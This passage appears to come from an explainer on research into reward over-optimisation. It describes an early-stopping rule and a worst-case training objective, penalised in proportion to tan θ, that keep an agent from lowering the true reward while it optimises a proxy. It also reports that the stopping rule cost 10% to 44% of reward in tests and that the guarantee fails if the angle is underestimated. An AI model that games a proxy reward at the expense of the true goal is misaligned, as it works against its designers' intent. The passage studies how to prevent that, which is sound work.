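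They also derive an objective for training an agent by the worst case from the start. It rewards behaviour that serves the proxy and subtracts a penalty for behaviour in any other direction, which might lower some possible true reward. The penalty is proportional to tan θ, so it is three times as large at 60 degrees as at 30.

In the tests, stopping early prevented the fall in true reward every time, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. Reward is lost for the reason Armstrong gave, which is that training stops as soon as reward would fall under one possible reward function, even if it would rise under most of the others. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is larger than the designers assumed, the guarantee no longer holds, and the true reward may fall as far as it would have without the stopping rule.
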